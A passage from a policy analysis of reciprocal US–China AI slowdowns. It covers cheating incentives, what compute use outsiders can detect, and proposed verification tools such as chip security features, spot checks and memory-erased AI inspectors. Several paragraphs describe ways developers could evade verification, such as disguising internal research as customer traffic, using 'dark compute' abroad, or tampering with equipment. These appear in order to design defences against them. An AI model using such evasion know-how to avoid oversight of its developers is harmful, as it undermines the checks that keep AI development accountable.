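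A hypothetical example shows how restraint could build up. The United States slows its developers by 10% and China does the same. The United States then increases the slowdown to 20% and waits for China to match it. American developers now progress at 80% of their normal speed and Chinese ones at 90%, so the American lead shrinks by a tenth of a month each month. If China has not matched the increase after six months, the United States has lost 0.6 months of its lead and can return to 10%.

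The more both countries slow down, the more lead the United States loses if China cheats. If both are at half speed and China secretly returns to full speed, the United States loses half a month of lead for every month it fails to notice. Assuming American restraint does not slow China, the loss is the size of the American slowdown multiplied by the time it takes to detect the cheating. A government willing to lose two months of lead that needs six months to notice could slow down by at most a third. If it could notice within two months and restart immediately, it could stop completely.

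China's incentive to follow also depends on how long the United States would take to respond if China sped up. If the response were quick, China could gain little by speeding up and would lose the benefits of American restraint. If it took a year, China might use that time to catch up.

For such a rule to work, American officials would need to know how much compute Chinese developers devote to new models, how capable their best models are, and whether Beijing enforces its own rules. Public benchmarks are a poor trigger because they leave out unreleased models, and estimates of the gap based on them can be off by several months. A change in Chinese law is easy to see, but officials would also want evidence of enforcement, such as regulators refusing a permit or delaying a training run. Chinese officials would need comparable evidence about American developers, and they may not trust American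 auditors to provide it.

Even with good measurements, it may be hard to tell why Chinese progress has changed. Chinese companies learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. China would then appear to be following the rule when its government had done nothing, and the United States would tighten its limits in return for no restraint. Conversely, a strong new Chinese model might come from a training run that finished before China adopted its limits, and the United States would then loosen its own limits just as China began to comply.

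American companies would also have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress if that loosened their own limits. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the triggers into law and having an agency such as CAISI determine when they are met. The hotline might also help if it let each side ask about a suspicious sign before changing its rule.

The AI Futures Project thinks something similar could happen among companies. If they all trusted the same risk assessments, each could reduce its risk a little and wait for the others to do the same. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, because a single company that broke away could send everyone back to racing.

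### How visible each activity is

The largest training runs are the easiest to detect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, including cooling and networking, and its owner has to buy the chips, put up a building and connect it to a power supply. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to look for such sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of the chip supply chain, much as they track nuclear material.

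These methods can find a data centre but often cannot show what it is being used for. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, and satellites would not detect it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 23 days and would be somewhat easier to identify, particularly with help from a human source. Enforcing a low limit on training therefore requires continuous monitoring inside the data centre.

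Internal use is harder still to distinguish from ordinary service. A research agent and a customer's chatbot can run the same finished model on the same chips and use similar amounts of electricity. An instrument that could distinguish training from running finished models would help enforce a training limit, but it might classify a building full of research agents as normal commercial use. Some training also looks like service, because in reinforcement learning the model attempts many tasks before its developer uses the results to adjust it.

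Network traffic can help show how a company divides its compute, because answers to customers leave the data centre while much of the agents' work stays inside. The AI Futures Project suggests using network taps to check this division, though it recognises that simple versions could invade users' privacy. A developer might also disguise research as work for customers by sending it to a cooperative outside company.

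| Activity | What outsiders may see | What they would need access to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | Chip purchases, construction, power and heat | The size and purpose of the run |
| Training near 10²⁴ FLOP | A data centre in operation | Almost everything about the run |
| Internal use for AI research | A data centre in operation, and perhaps little outgoing traffic | Which model is running and what it is working on |
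| Military use | Equipment, exercises and use in combat | Whether the software requires human approval |

A rule on automated research, such as a minimum age for models used in research, would need auditors who can inspect a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in American companies could do this. It expects agreement on auditors between the United States and China to be harder, and a Chinese laboratory would have strong reasons to keep Americans away from its methods.

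A limit on the total compute for developing new models would be easier to verify across a border. Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments, so the limit would slow them without requiring inspectors to read their work. It would do little to slow improvements that need few experiments, but greater openness could help with those. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, both countries publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives a company less reason to pay for advances that its rivals can use.

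### What verification can do now

Governments could verify a simple halt with existing methods, but doing so would be very disruptive. The Institute for Progress thinks that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. The AI Futures Project says that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. A slower pace is harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on machines that are still running.

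The institute describes four technologies that might do this without revealing a developer's secrets:

- **Meters in data centres** would record limited information, such as power use, and infer what kind of work is running.
- **Secure features in chips** would confirm certain facts about how their owner uses them. Nvidia already sells a less robust version.
- **Spot checks** would automatically repeat a small part of the work to see whether the result matches what the developer declared.
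- **AI inspectors** would examine confidential records, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then have their memory erased.

None of these is mature, and most promising verification technologies have no working prototype. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of the problem. Equipment is another obstacle, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

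Besides a verifiable data centre, the institute wants shared test clusters and research programmes at the US defence and science agencies. It also proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters and sign mock agreements about how to use them. The organisers would pay teams to cheat without being caught, or to prove that another team had cheated. This is a sensible way to test the equipment, since a government that wanted to break a real agreement would try to tamper with the equipment.

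Even perfect equipment can check only the data centres where it is installed. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute", and both groups want governments to start looking for them early. Some of these chips may be outside China. According to the institute, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand.

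American export policy has mixed effects on this search. The November restrictions should leave Chinese developers with less compute, but Chinese companies that rent chips abroad leave records with foreign data-centre operators, which they wouldn't do if they built their own clusters at home. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy, as it tries to develop its own supply. American sales records will then cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to find the rest.
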